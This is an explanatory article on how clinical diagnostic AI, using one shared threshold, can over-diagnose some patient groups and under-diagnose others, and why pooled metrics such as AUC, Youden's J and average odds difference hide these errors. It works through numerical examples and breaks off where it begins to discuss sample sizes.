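# Over-diagnosis in some patient groups and under-diagnosis in others: how clinical AI produces opposite errors and why overall scores hide them

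## The two errors and the threshold that trades them

Diagnostic AI models estimate how likely a patient is to have a given disease from inputs such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of a mole, a set of blood results or a written history. The output is usually a score, and the developer or the hospital picks a cut-off. The model flags every patient who scores at or above the cut-off, and those patients go on to a further test, a specialist or an operation. A model over-diagnoses when it flags a patient who does not have the disease (a false positive), and under-diagnoses when it does not flag a patient who has it (a false negative).

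A clinical model normally applies the same cut-off, called a shared threshold, to every patient. This can lead it to over-diagnose one group and under-diagnose another while its average performance across all patients looks fine. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made this pattern widely known.

### One model, one cut-off

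ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses this model as its worked example, with data from 894 women. At the 10% cut-off that doctors often recommend for ADNEX, the women fall into four cells.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
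|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk of 10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The miss rate is the share of those same patients whom it doesn't flag, 20 of 434, or 5%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags, 164 of 460, or 36%. Many papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The positive predictive value, read across the top row, is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 414 of 578, or 72%. Prevalence is the share of the whole group with the disease, 434 of 894, or 49%.

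Prevalence was that high because these women were already due to have surgery. In a clinic where only 5% of tumours are malignant, a model with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would flag about 48 cancers and 339 benign tumours among 1,000 women, and its positive predictive value would drop from 72% to 12%. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, which draws its lessons from tuberculosis testing, makes the general point that, whatever the sensitivity and specificity, prevalence determines how many cases a test misses and how many healthy people are treated. Two patient groups can therefore have identical error rates but very different positive predictive values.

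A test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between patient groups. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial, describes them as generally considered stable for a given test, unlike predictive values. That is a reasonable rule of thumb only while the kind of patient stays the same.

All these figures were calculated at one cut-off, whereas the AUC describes the score itself. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose three sick patients score 80, 60 and 40 out of 100, and three healthy ones score 50, 30 and 10. The sick patient scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient (the exception is 40 against 50), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5. The ADNEX data contain 199,640 such pairs, and the AUC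 of 0.91 means the model put about 182,000 of them in the right order.

The AUC measures only the order in which a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. No woman could then score above 1%, so nobody would reach the 10% cut-off, and the model would miss all 434 cancers with an AUC of 0.91.

Calibration is how well predicted risks match what happens, which the AUC does not measure. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 10%, about ten of them should turn out to have the disease. ADNEX's predicted risks in this sample added up to roughly 353 cancers, but there were 434, so on average the model underestimated women's risk. Two models with nearly identical AUCs can differ sharply in calibration, as *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* notes in a review of risk scores for heart surgery. The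 same review reports that studies of medical prediction models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

### Moving the cut-off

For the six patients described earlier, a cut-off of 55 flags the sick patients who scored 80 and 60, misses the one who scored 40, and raises no false alarms. A cut-off of 35 catches all three sick patients but also flags the healthy one who scored 50. No cut-off gets all six right, because the sick patient at 40 scored lower than the healthy patient at 50. Lowering the cut-off from 55 to 35 swaps a miss for a false alarm without changing how well the model separates sick patients from healthy ones.

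In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made this trade by changing only the cut-offs applied to one trained model's scores. The scores covered five rare findings on 1,500 chest radiographs from the VinDr-CXR collection. Their starting rule maximised F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The alternative rules maximised sensitivity in the worst-served group, provided a minimum share of positive calls was correct.

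| Rule for the cut-offs | Missed per 100 real findings | Positive calls per 100 radiographs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise F1 | 47 | 4.9 |
| At least 1 call in 10 correct | 31 | 18.2 |
| At least 1 call in 20 correct | 27 | 38.9 |

The first step down in the cut-offs added 13 positive calls per 100 radiographs and prevented 16 misses per 100 findings. The next step added 21 more calls but prevented only four more misses. At the lowest cut-offs, the model made about 580 positive calls on a test set with 56 rare findings, so more than 500 of those calls were wrong. The miss rates are rough because each finding had only 3 to 19 cases. Pham and colleagues saw the same trade-off on a much larger set of 78,946 images, though both changes were smaller. Between their first rule and their last, misses fell from 87 to 74 per 100 rare findings, while positive calls rose from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 images.

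Choosing a cut-off is therefore a medical judgement about how many false alarms to accept for each extra case detected, and no performance statistic can determine it. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a 10% cut-off for ADNEX means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman with cancer. Clinicians from different countries gave acceptable cut-offs ranging from 5% (19 unnecessary operations) to 40% (one and a half).

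General-purpose models that answer in words have no visible cut-off, but even the newest make both errors. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) gave three of them 40 clinical photographs that often showed serious abnormalities and 40 that mostly showed normal findings or harmless variation. On the abnormal set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a false negative rate of 27.5%, against 10% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 7.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On the mostly normal set, Claude had the lowest false positive rate, at 25%, against 37.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 35% for Gemini. With only 40 photographs in each set, the small gaps mean little (10% against 7.5% is a difference of one photograph). Still, Claude had the most misses and the fewest false alarms, which is the pattern a stricter cut-off would produce.

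### Two meanings of overdiagnosis

Epidemiologists use the word "overdiagnosis" differently. Brodersen (2017), in *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis*, defines it as the diagnosis of abnormalities that would never cause symptoms, illness or death. The disease is real and the test correctly detects it, but the patient would have been no worse off without knowing, and treatment can only do harm.

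Breast screening produces both false positives and overdiagnosis. In *Modeling Study*, Trentham-Dietz, Chapman and colleagues (2024) used six models to simulate American women who have a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. Per 1,000 women screened, the median results were 1,376 false-positive recalls, 14 overdiagnosed cancers and 8.2 deaths averted. A false-positive recall means more imaging for a woman without cancer, who eventually learns that she is well. The count exceeds 1,000 because many women have more than one such recall over up to 18 rounds of screening. An overdiagnosed cancer is one that nobody would have diagnosed in the woman's lifetime without screening, but once it is found she becomes a cancer patient and is usually treated.

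In the two-by-two table, an overdiagnosed woman counts as a true positive and raises the model's sensitivity. A model that is very good at finding harmless cancers will therefore look excellent on every measure described so far, and checking against biopsy results won't reveal the problem. A doctor can't identify an overdiagnosed woman either, because at diagnosis her tumour looks like one that would have killed her. Brodersen proposes measuring overdiagnosis in populations, by following a screened and an unscreened group for long enough after a trial ends to see whether the screened group still has more diagnoses. The result depends heavily on the length of follow-up. In a European trial of prostate screening, the number of overdiagnosed men per death prevented was 47 after nine years and 27 after thirteen. The count of 14 cancers in the breast models is therefore much less certain than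 the count of 1,376 recalls.

Hardly anyone outside epidemiology uses the word this way. In the *Survey of public definitions of the term ‘overdiagnosis’ in the UK*, nine people who had met the term before (7.7%) gave a definition consistent with the technical one, as did one person who had not (0.4%). One of the accepted answers combined the two senses, as "a false positive or a positive on something that would not harm you".

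In AI papers, "over-diagnosis" mostly means a false positive. The hyphenated term has that meaning below, and the other sense is always written as "overdiagnosis in the epidemiological sense."

### When the model predicts "no finding"

The names of the errors can also confuse readers of chest radiograph research. Public collections of these images have labels for particular diseases and a "no finding" label for images with none of them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues studied the model's prediction of "no finding". A positive prediction then means that the patient looks healthy, so a false positive is an under-diagnosis and a false negative is an over-diagnosis, the reverse of the usual meaning.

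| What happens to the patient | Name if the model predicts disease | Name if the model predicts "no finding" |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, but passed as healthy (under-diagnosis) | False negative | False positive |
| Healthy, but flagged as sick (over-diagnosis) | False positive | False negative |

If ADNEX's positive result were "benign" instead of "malignant", its 20 missed cancers would count as false positives and its false positive rate would be 5% instead of 36%, although nothing would have changed for any of the women.

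Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use both directions in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They measure under-diagnosis as the false positive rate for "no finding" and as the false negative rate for the three diseases they study: fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart. Chavoshi, Li and colleagues follow the reversed convention for 1.3 million radiographs in *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. The reversed convention suits triage, where a patient whom a model wrongly clears goes to the back of the queue, so researchers want one number for wrongful clearing whatever the disease. But the number is coarse. If a model detects fluid around the lungs and misses a tumour in the same image, it has correctly withheld "no finding", so the missed tumour does not count as under-diagnosis.

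Changing the label from "disease" to "no finding" reverses the prevalence as well as the errors. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) report that "no finding" images make up 8% to 10% of CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and 29% to 38% of MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, depending on the patients' race. Healthy-looking images are the minority in both. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used the threshold with the highest F1 for all groups. Van Calster and colleagues object to F1 partly because its value changes when the labels are swapped. On the ADNEX table, it is 0.82 for "malignant" and 0.76 for "benign". Maximising F1 on "no finding" can therefore give a different threshold from maximising it on "disease", and so a different balance of misses and false alarms.

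Sensitivity and false positive rate below always refer to disease, including where the original paper has them the other way round.

### Opposite errors in two groups

The example of the six patients can include two more groups, with the same cut-off of 55 for everyone. In the second group, every score is 20 points higher, for the sick and the healthy alike. In the third, the scores are less informative about who is sick.

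| Group | Sick patients | Healthy patients | AUC | Errors at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original six | 80, 60, 40 | 50, 30, 10 | 0.89 | 1 miss, no false alarms |
| All scores 20 higher | 100, 80, 60 | 70, 50, 30 | 0.89 | No misses, 1 false alarm |
| Poorer ranking | 80, 40, 30 | 70, 50, 10 | 0.56 | 2 misses, 1 false alarm |

The model ranks patients equally well in both groups, but it under-diagnoses the original group and over-diagnoses the one with higher scores, because raising the scores by 20 points has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 20 points. This is a score shift. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared threshold as a different operating point in each group. In the paper's models, the group with the lowest false positive rate also tends to have the lowest sensitivity, as expected with a score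 shift.

The group with the poorer ranking does worse than the original six on both kinds of error, and moving the cut-off cannot fix this. A cut-off of 25, for example, would catch all three sick patients but also flag two of the three healthy ones. The remedy for a ranking difference is a better model, as Lotfinia and colleagues say, whereas moving the cut-off can correct for a score shift.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues relied on the same contrast. They reasoned that if a model were just noisier for some patients, its misses and false alarms should both rise. They found that the groups with more under-diagnosis generally had less over-diagnosis, and concluded that the model was selectively labelling those patients as healthy. This inverse relation is evidence against pure noise, but it does not show what causes the difference between groups. A shift in one group's scores would produce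 the same pattern even if the model ranked patients equally well in every group. Real groups can also have both problems at once, with scores that are too low and that rank patients poorly. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues do not expect AUCs to be equal across all groups, since the difficulty of reading an image often varies with factors such as the patient's age.

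## How opposite errors cancel in overall scores

A model's overall figures can look respectable despite a score shift. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 10,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease. Within each group, the scores of sick and healthy patients follow separate normal (bell-shaped) curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the model scored both groups alike, healthy patients would average 0 and sick patients 2. Instead, it scores everyone in A 0.5 points too high and everyone in B 0.5 points too low. Both groups share a threshold of 1.0, midway between 0 and 2.

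The average sick patient in A scores 2.5, which is 1.5 points above the threshold, and the model detects 93.3% of sick patients. In B the average sick patient scores 1.5, half a point above the threshold, and the model detects 69.1%. Healthy patients average 0.5 in A and −0.5 in B, which puts many more of them above the threshold in A.

| | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
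| Missed | 67 | 309 | 376 |
| Sensitivity | 0.933 | 0.691 | 0.812 |
| Healthy patients | 9,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| False alarms | 2,777 | 601 | 3,378 |
| False positive rate | 0.309 | 0.067 | 0.188 |

Over all patients, the model catches 81% of disease cases and wrongly flags 19% of healthy patients. Neither figure is close to the actual rate in either group. Group B has more than four times as many missed cases as group A, but less than a quarter as many false alarms.

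The two errors cancel only partly. Without the shift, both groups would have a sensitivity of 0.841 and a false positive rate of 0.159, so the shift adds about 60 misses and 520 false alarms overall. But pooled sensitivity falls by only 3 points, from 84% to 81%, while group B's falls by 15. Someone evaluating the model would see the 81% and couldn't know that it could have been 84%.

### Scores that come out the same in both groups

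The obvious remedy is to report results for each group separately. Whether that helps depends on which score goes into the report.

| | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.896 |
| Youden's J | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Accuracy | 0.716 | 0.909 | 0.812 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 53% | 32% |
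| Share of patients flagged | 37% | 13% | 25% |

The AUC is equal because shifting a group's scores doesn't change their order within the group. Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (*AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, 2026) warn that the AUC alone doesn't show whether error rates are equitable at the clinic's chosen threshold. The same pattern appears in real models, most clearly on chest radiographs.

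Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, depends on the threshold but is still equal for A and B. A's sensitivity and false positive rate are both 0.242 higher than B's, so the differences cancel. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is also equal because it is just J plus 1, divided by 2. Van Calster and colleagues criticise choosing thresholds by J because this assumes that sensitivity and specificity matter equally, which is almost never true in medicine. The same assumption hides the difference between A and B, because a loss of 24 points in sensitivity is fully offset by 24 fewer false alarms per 100 healthy patients.

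This exact tie depends on the threshold lying midway between the groups. With a threshold of 1.5, J would be 0.683 in A and 0.477 in B, and with a threshold of 0.5 the two values would swap. An evaluator could therefore conclude that the model works better for A or better for B, depending only on the threshold. The midway threshold is still a realistic choice. A developer who picked the threshold with the highest J over all 20,000 patients would choose exactly 1.0, the only threshold at which J is the same in both groups.

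Accuracy and F1 are both higher for group B, even though the model misses almost a third of the sick patients there. Accuracy is the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, and with nine healthy patients for every sick one, it depends mostly on how many false alarms the model raises. An evaluator who looked only for the group with the lowest accuracy would try to improve the model for A and do nothing about the 309 sick patients it misses in B.

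*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) shows that a group's AUC equals one half plus the average of J over cut-offs drawn from that group's own scores. A's scores are one point higher than B's, so its AUC averages J over cut-offs that are one point higher. But a hospital uses the same cut-off for both groups, and 37% of patients in A score above the cut-off of 1.0, compared with 13% in B.

The paper proposes averaging J over the same cut-offs in both groups and suggests two ways to choose them. Using only the cut-off in force gives 0.625 for both A and B, so the fix fails in this example. Drawing the cut-offs from the combined scores of both groups gives 0.337 for A and 0.456 for B, which at least shows a gap. However, this average favours B for much the same reason as accuracy does. Most patients are healthy, so most of the cut-offs are low, and at low cut-offs the model raises many false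 alarms in A. The paper leaves open whether this weighting is a sensible default.

### Comparing patients across groups

The pooled AUC of about 0.896 is lower than the AUC of 0.921 in each group, which should make an evaluator suspicious. The pooled AUC isn't just an average of the two, because it also covers pairs in which the sick patient comes from one group and the healthy patient from the other. The 2,000 sick and 18,000 healthy patients form 36 million sick-healthy pairs, 9 million of each kind below.

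| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Difference in average score | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 | 0.921 |
| B | B | 2 | 0.921 |
| A | B | 3 | 0.983 |
| B | A | 1 | 0.760 |

The pooled AUC is the average of the four shares. Pairs of a sick patient from B and a healthy patient from A make up a quarter of all pairs but 58% of those ranked in the wrong order.

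Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced the last two rows as a measure of their own, the cross-group AUC, which they write as xAUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy patient from the other. For normal curves they give a formula:

cross-group AUC = Φ( (average score of the sick in one group − average score of the healthy in the other) ÷ √(sum of the two variances) )

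Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Both variances are 1, so the divisor is √2, or 1.414. For the sick in A and the healthy in B, 3 ÷ 1.414 is 2.12, so the AUC is Φ(2.12), or 0.983. For the sick in B and the healthy in A, 1 ÷ 1.414 is 0.71, so the AUC is 0.760. These two cross-group AUCs differ by 0.223, although the ordinary AUCs are equal. Kallus and Zhou also prove that the pooled AUC is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group AUCs. If an AUC compares the sick in one group with the healthy in another or the same group, its weight is the first group's share of all the sick multiplied by the second group's share of all the healthy.

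Kallus and Zhou's main case was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its critics had correctly pointed to unequal error rates between Black and white defendants, and its maker had correctly answered that the AUCs were similar. In a model that Kallus and Zhou trained on the COMPAS data, the AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white ones, so by that measure the model was slightly better for Black defendants. The gap was much larger in comparisons across groups. The model ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a Black defendant who did in 81% of pairs, but ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who did in only 60%. A second algorithm, built to optimise ranking directly, produced nearly the same gap (83% and 60%).

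A medical model predicted coronary heart disease over ten years from seven measurements on 4,658 people in the Framingham study. Its AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. The model ranked a man who went on to develop heart disease above a woman who did not in 79.5% of pairs, but it ranked a woman who developed it above a man who did not in only 73.7%.

The Framingham gap is harder to interpret than the gap between A and B. A and B have the same prevalence, so nothing about the patients justifies the shift. Men, however, develop heart disease at a higher rate than women of the same age, so even a model that estimated risk accurately would tend to give men higher scores. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when prevalence differs between groups, calling a cross-group gap unfair requires believing that randomly drawn members of both groups should face similar chances of misranking.

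*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) examines software that scores online comments for toxicity, and compares its scores for each group with its scores for all the other data. On simple test sentences containing the word "homosexual", an early version of the Perspective classifier had a within-group AUC of 0.98, so it separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly. But toxic sentences from the rest of the data outscored harmless ones containing the word in only 43% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

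Even the cross-group AUC can miss a small shift in scores between groups. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulations, every toxic comment in a group still scored above every harmless one, and the cross-group values stayed at 0.99 and 1.0 despite a clear shift. They therefore added the average equality gap, which compares only cases with the same true label. For a disease model, it is the chance that a sick patient from one group scores higher than a sick patient from the other, minus one half. A second version does the same for healthy patients. A gap of zero means no shift. In the invented example, a sick patient from A scores higher than a sick patient from B in 76% of pairs, as does a healthy patient from A compared with a healthy patient from B, so both gaps are 0.26.

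Borkan and colleagues prefer measures without a threshold, since the choice of threshold can change the results drastically. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues want error rates at the threshold that the clinic uses. These positions are largely compatible. The within-group AUC fails here because it only compares patients within the same group, whereas the cross-group AUC compares patients in A with patients in B and still needs no threshold. But a hospital can't work out from a cross-group AUC of 0.760 that the model will miss 309 patients, so it also needs the error rates at its own threshold.

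### Predicted risks that average out

Calibration errors can cancel in the same way. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that the model also gives each patient a predicted risk, and that these risks average 12.5% in A and 7.5% in B. The true frequency is 10% in both groups. The model then predicts 1,250 cases in A and 750 in B, for a total of 2,000, which matches the number of patients who are sick. The ratio of observed to expected cases, which Van Calster and colleagues list as the simplest check of calibration, is 0.80 in A, 1.33 in B and 1.00 overall.

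A perfect overall ratio may result from a common repair. Developers often recalibrate a model by fitting a logistic regression to its output. When that regression includes an intercept, as it normally does, the predicted cases in the data used for the fit add up to the observed cases. If the developer fits one regression to everybody, any excess of predicted cases in A must equal the shortfall in B. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this kind of recalibration keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so it cannot undo the shift between the groups.

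A calibration plot is a more demanding check because it compares predicted with observed risk at every level, but a plot for all patients together can also look perfect. Suppose instead that the developer sets the predicted risk for each score to the frequency of disease among all patients with that score. The pooled plot would then follow the diagonal exactly. At the threshold score of 1.0, the predicted risk would be 10%, matching the share of all patients with that score who are sick. But 3.9% of patients in A with that score are sick, compared with 23.2% in B. Near the threshold, a doctor who believes that a 10% risk justifies a biopsy would send patients from A for biopsy when their risk is about 4% and send patients from B home when their risk is about 23%.

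Separate plots for each group would reveal these opposite errors. Van Calster and colleagues describe such plots as one way to check for fairness and draw them for women before and after menopause. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) likewise focuses mainly on agreement between predicted and observed risk within subgroups. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, is the average size of the error across bins of patients grouped by predicted risk. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing tool for clinical risk models, computes it for each group but adds the largest error in any bin, because even within a group an average can conceal one badly miscalibrated region.

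### Why a pooled target forces an offset

The example follows from a general rule: a pooled rate is a weighted mean of the group rates. For sensitivity, the weights are each group's share of all the sick:

pooled sensitivity = (A's share of the sick × A's sensitivity) + (B's share of the sick × B's sensitivity)

With half of the sick patients in each group, pooled sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.933 + 0.5 × 0.691 = 0.812. The pooled false positive rate is calculated the same way, but weighted by each group's share of healthy patients. These shares can differ from the shares of sick patients, and both pooled rates change with the mix of patients. If 30% of B's patients were sick instead of 10%, B would have three quarters of all sick patients but less than half of the healthy ones. Pooled sensitivity would fall from 0.812 to 0.752 and the pooled false positive rate would rise from 0.188 to 0.203, even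 though both rates within each group would stay the same.

Now suppose a developer sets the threshold to reach a target sensitivity over all patients. A weighted mean can equal the target only if the distances above and below it balance:

sick patients in A × (A's sensitivity − target) = sick patients in B × (target − B's sensitivity)

If one group is above the target, another must be below it. The only alternative is for every group to hit the target exactly, which no single threshold can achieve when one group's scores are shifted relative to another's.

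Lotfinia and colleagues set their thresholds this way, as developers commonly do. For each of their chest radiograph models, they took the images known to show the finding and put the threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores, so that the model caught 80% of findings in the validation data. The same target in the invented example requires a threshold of 1.05, which gives a sensitivity of 0.926 in A and 0.674 in B. The developer can truthfully report 80%. (The balance is exact only in the data used for tuning. At a new hospital, the pooled figure itself may miss the target.)

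Setting a higher target for pooled sensitivity narrows the gap in missed cases but widens the gap in false alarms. At a pooled sensitivity of 95%, the model would catch 99% of sick patients in group A and 91% in group B. It would also flag 63% of healthy patients in group A and 25% in group B.

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) gives a similar formula for the share of patients the model flags: prevalence times sensitivity, plus the share of healthy patients times the false positive rate. For A, this is 0.1 × 0.933 + 0.9 × 0.309, or 37%, and for B it is 13%. Since both groups have the same prevalence, the difference reveals the shift, and a hospital could notice it before learning which patients were sick. But differences in prevalence, sensitivity and false positive rate can offset one another. If 49% of B's patients were sick, the model would flag 37% of each group while still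 missing 31% of the sick patients in B and 7% in A. Equal flag rates are therefore poor evidence that the model makes the same errors in both groups.

### Cancellation and dilution

An overall score can also look good because the group the model serves badly is small. This effect, called dilution, can occur without opposite errors in another group. Suppose a model flags 98% of healthy patients in a group that makes up 2% of all healthy patients, and 20% of healthy patients outside that group. The pooled false positive rate is then 21.6%, less than two points higher than it would be without the small group.

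*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found a group almost that extreme. The study used an algorithm to search for groups of patients in whom a model for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, performed differently. In one of these groups, sensitivity was 0.984 and specificity 0.017, so the model flagged nearly everyone, sick or healthy. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the groups that the algorithm found, a wider spread than between groups defined by recorded patient details. (Some of that spread may come from prevalence, which ran from 8% to 61%.)

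Distinguishing cancellation from dilution requires a reference point other than the pooled figure. Unless all groups are equal, some will be above the pooled average and others below it, so that pattern alone doesn't show cancellation. In the invented example, the reference is the unshifted model's sensitivity of 0.841. Group A's sensitivity is 0.092 above this and group B's is 0.150 below it, so the errors do run in opposite directions. A clinical target can also serve as the reference.

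The two problems respond differently to a change in group sizes. If the threshold stays at 1.0 but B makes up only 5% of the 20,000 patients, pooled sensitivity becomes 0.921 and the pooled false positive rate 0.296, both close to A's own figures. Most of the cancellation is gone. The pooled figures now show the high rate of false alarms in A but barely reflect the misses in B, because B has only 100 sick patients, of whom the model misses 31.

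Tuning the threshold to a pooled target can harm a group much more when that group is small. Suppose B holds 10% of the sick patients and the developer again wants 80% sensitivity overall. The threshold that achieves this is 1.53, which gives a sensitivity of 0.835 in A and 0.489 in B, so more than half of the sick patients in B go undetected. With the same score curves but equal numbers of sick patients in each group, sensitivity in B was 0.674. Because A now has nine times as many sick patients as B, A largely determines the threshold, and a surplus of 3.5 points in A offsets a shortfall of 31 points in B.

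Small groups are also hard to measure. *KAISEN* notes that the number of sick patients in the smaller group limits how precisely sensitivity can be compared, however many healthy patients that group has. Borkan and colleagues built their cross-group AUC so that each value always includes the sick or the healthy patients of the group in question, which prevents results from other groups from diluting that group's results. The estimate will still be rough if the group contains only a handful of sick patients.

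### Fairness scores that average the two gaps

Some evaluators use scores designed to compare groups, but there is no agreed choice among these scores. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, say that the definition of fairness itself remains unclear. A popular score is the average odds difference. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes a software toolkit, defines it as the average of the differences between two groups in sensitivity and in false positive rate, and interprets a value of 0 as equal benefit for both groups.

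The differences between A and B do not cancel in this score. Both of A's rates are 0.242 higher than B's, so the average difference is also 0.242. If an evaluator enters A as the disadvantaged group, the toolkit treats a positive value as a greater benefit for A. That makes sense when a positive prediction is something people want, such as a loan, but here the predictions counted as a benefit include 2,777 false alarms in A.

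The average odds difference does cancel when one group has more of both kinds of error. An example uses two more invented groups, C and D, with the same threshold of 1.0. Group D has no shift, with a sensitivity of 0.841 and a false positive rate of 0.159. In group C, the sick score on average only 1 point higher than the healthy (1.5 against 0.5), so the model ranks these patients less well. Its sensitivity there is 0.691 and its false positive rate is 0.309. Sensitivity is therefore 15 percentage points lower in C than in D and the false positive rate is 15 percentage points higher, and the average of −0.150 and +0.150 is zero. In the toolkit, a value of zero indicates that the groups benefit equally, although C is worse off on both measures.

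| Difference between the groups | A minus B (shifted scores) | C minus D (poorer ranking) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0 | −0.161 |
| Youden's J | 0 | −0.300 |
| Cross-group AUC | 0.223 | 0 |
| Average odds difference | 0.242 | 0 |
| Average of the absolute gaps | 0.242 | 0.150 |
| Larger of the two absolute gaps | 0.242 | 0.150 |
| Sensitivity | +0.242 | −0.150 |
| False positive rate | +0.242 | +0.150 |

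Each of the first four scores is zero for one of the two pairs. J subtracts the false positive rate from sensitivity, so it cancels when both rates rise together, whereas the average odds difference adds the gaps in the two rates, so it cancels when they move in opposite directions. An evaluator who relied on the AUC and J would find the problem in C but miss the one in A and B. An evaluator who used the cross-group AUC and the average odds difference would do the opposite.

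Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation. *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (2022) reports a version with absolute values beside the ordinary average. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that read retinal images, uses the larger of the two absolute gaps and states that this is not their average. *KAISEN* does the same. These scores are positive for both pairs of groups, but they discard the signs, which distinguish a score shift from poorer ranking. Lotfinia and colleagues note the same drawback in their own measure, the highest group value minus the lowest, so they separately report which groups have those values. The separate differences in sensitivity and false positive rate, in the last two rows of the table, keep the signs.

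## Testing a model for errors that run in opposite directions

An evaluator should choose the patient groups and the threshold before looking at any results. If the evaluator compares enough groups, a large gap will appear somewhere by chance. A different threshold can change which group seems worse off, as it did for A and B on Youden's J.

### Choosing the groups and the threshold

Models are usually tested by sex, age and race. Combinations of these groups should be tested too, because opposite errors can cancel out within a group just as they do across all patients. Suppose a model detects 93% of sick young men and sick older women but only 69% of sick older men and sick young women, with equal numbers of sick patients in all four groups. Its sensitivity is then 81% for men, for women, for the young and for the old, so the problem shows up only when the four combinations are tested separately.

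Nobody can list every combination of patient characteristics that might matter. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) uses an algorithm to search for groups in which a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients performs poorly. The algorithm searched 91 patient characteristics across 60,998 hospital stays and found 13 groups in which the model's AUC fell below a set minimum. Nine of these were combinations that checking one characteristic at a time would miss. For example, the AUC was 0.81 among patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, compared with 0.986 overall.

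Because this search compared groups by AUC, it would not have found A and B. An evaluator looking for opposite errors could run a similar search twice, once among sick patients for missed diagnoses and once among healthy patients for false alarms. Any search of this kind tends to pick out groups that look extreme partly by chance, so the evaluator should check the results on new patients.

The evaluator should test the model at the threshold the clinic will use. If hospital staff can adjust the threshold, the evaluator needs results at every setting they are likely to choose. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly recommends that makers of devices with several preset operating points describe the performance at those settings and explain how they selected them.

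### The results table

For groups A and B, the evaluator's table would look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 933 of 1,000 | 691 of 1,000 | |
| Sensitivity | 0.933 (0.916 to 0.947) | 0.691 (0.662 to 0.719) | +0.242 (+0.209 to +0.275) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 2,777 of 9,000 | 601 of 9,000 | |
| False positive rate | 0.309 (0.299 to 0.318) | 0.067 (0.062 to 0.072) | +0.242 (+0.231 to +0.253) |
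| AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0 |

The intervals show how far each rate could be from its true value because of sampling chance. The signs in the last column are worth keeping because they show that sensitivity and the false positive rate are both higher in A, which points to a score shift rather than poorer ranking.

To say that the model over-diagnoses group A and under-diagnoses group B, the evaluator also needs limits set in advance. Suppose the clinic requires a sensitivity of at least 0.80 and a false positive rate of at most 0.20. Group A meets the sensitivity limit but not the false positive limit, and group B does the reverse. Each of the four intervals lies entirely on one side of its limit. The pooled sensitivity of 0.812 and false positive rate of 0.188 meet both limits, so a clinic that checked only the pooled figures would approve the model.

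### How many patients the test needs

Many real test sets have far fewer than 1,000 sick patients per group. The next table shows, for different numbers of sick patients, how uncertain an observed sensitivity of 0.70 is and how many patients the evaluator needs in total to find that many sick ones.

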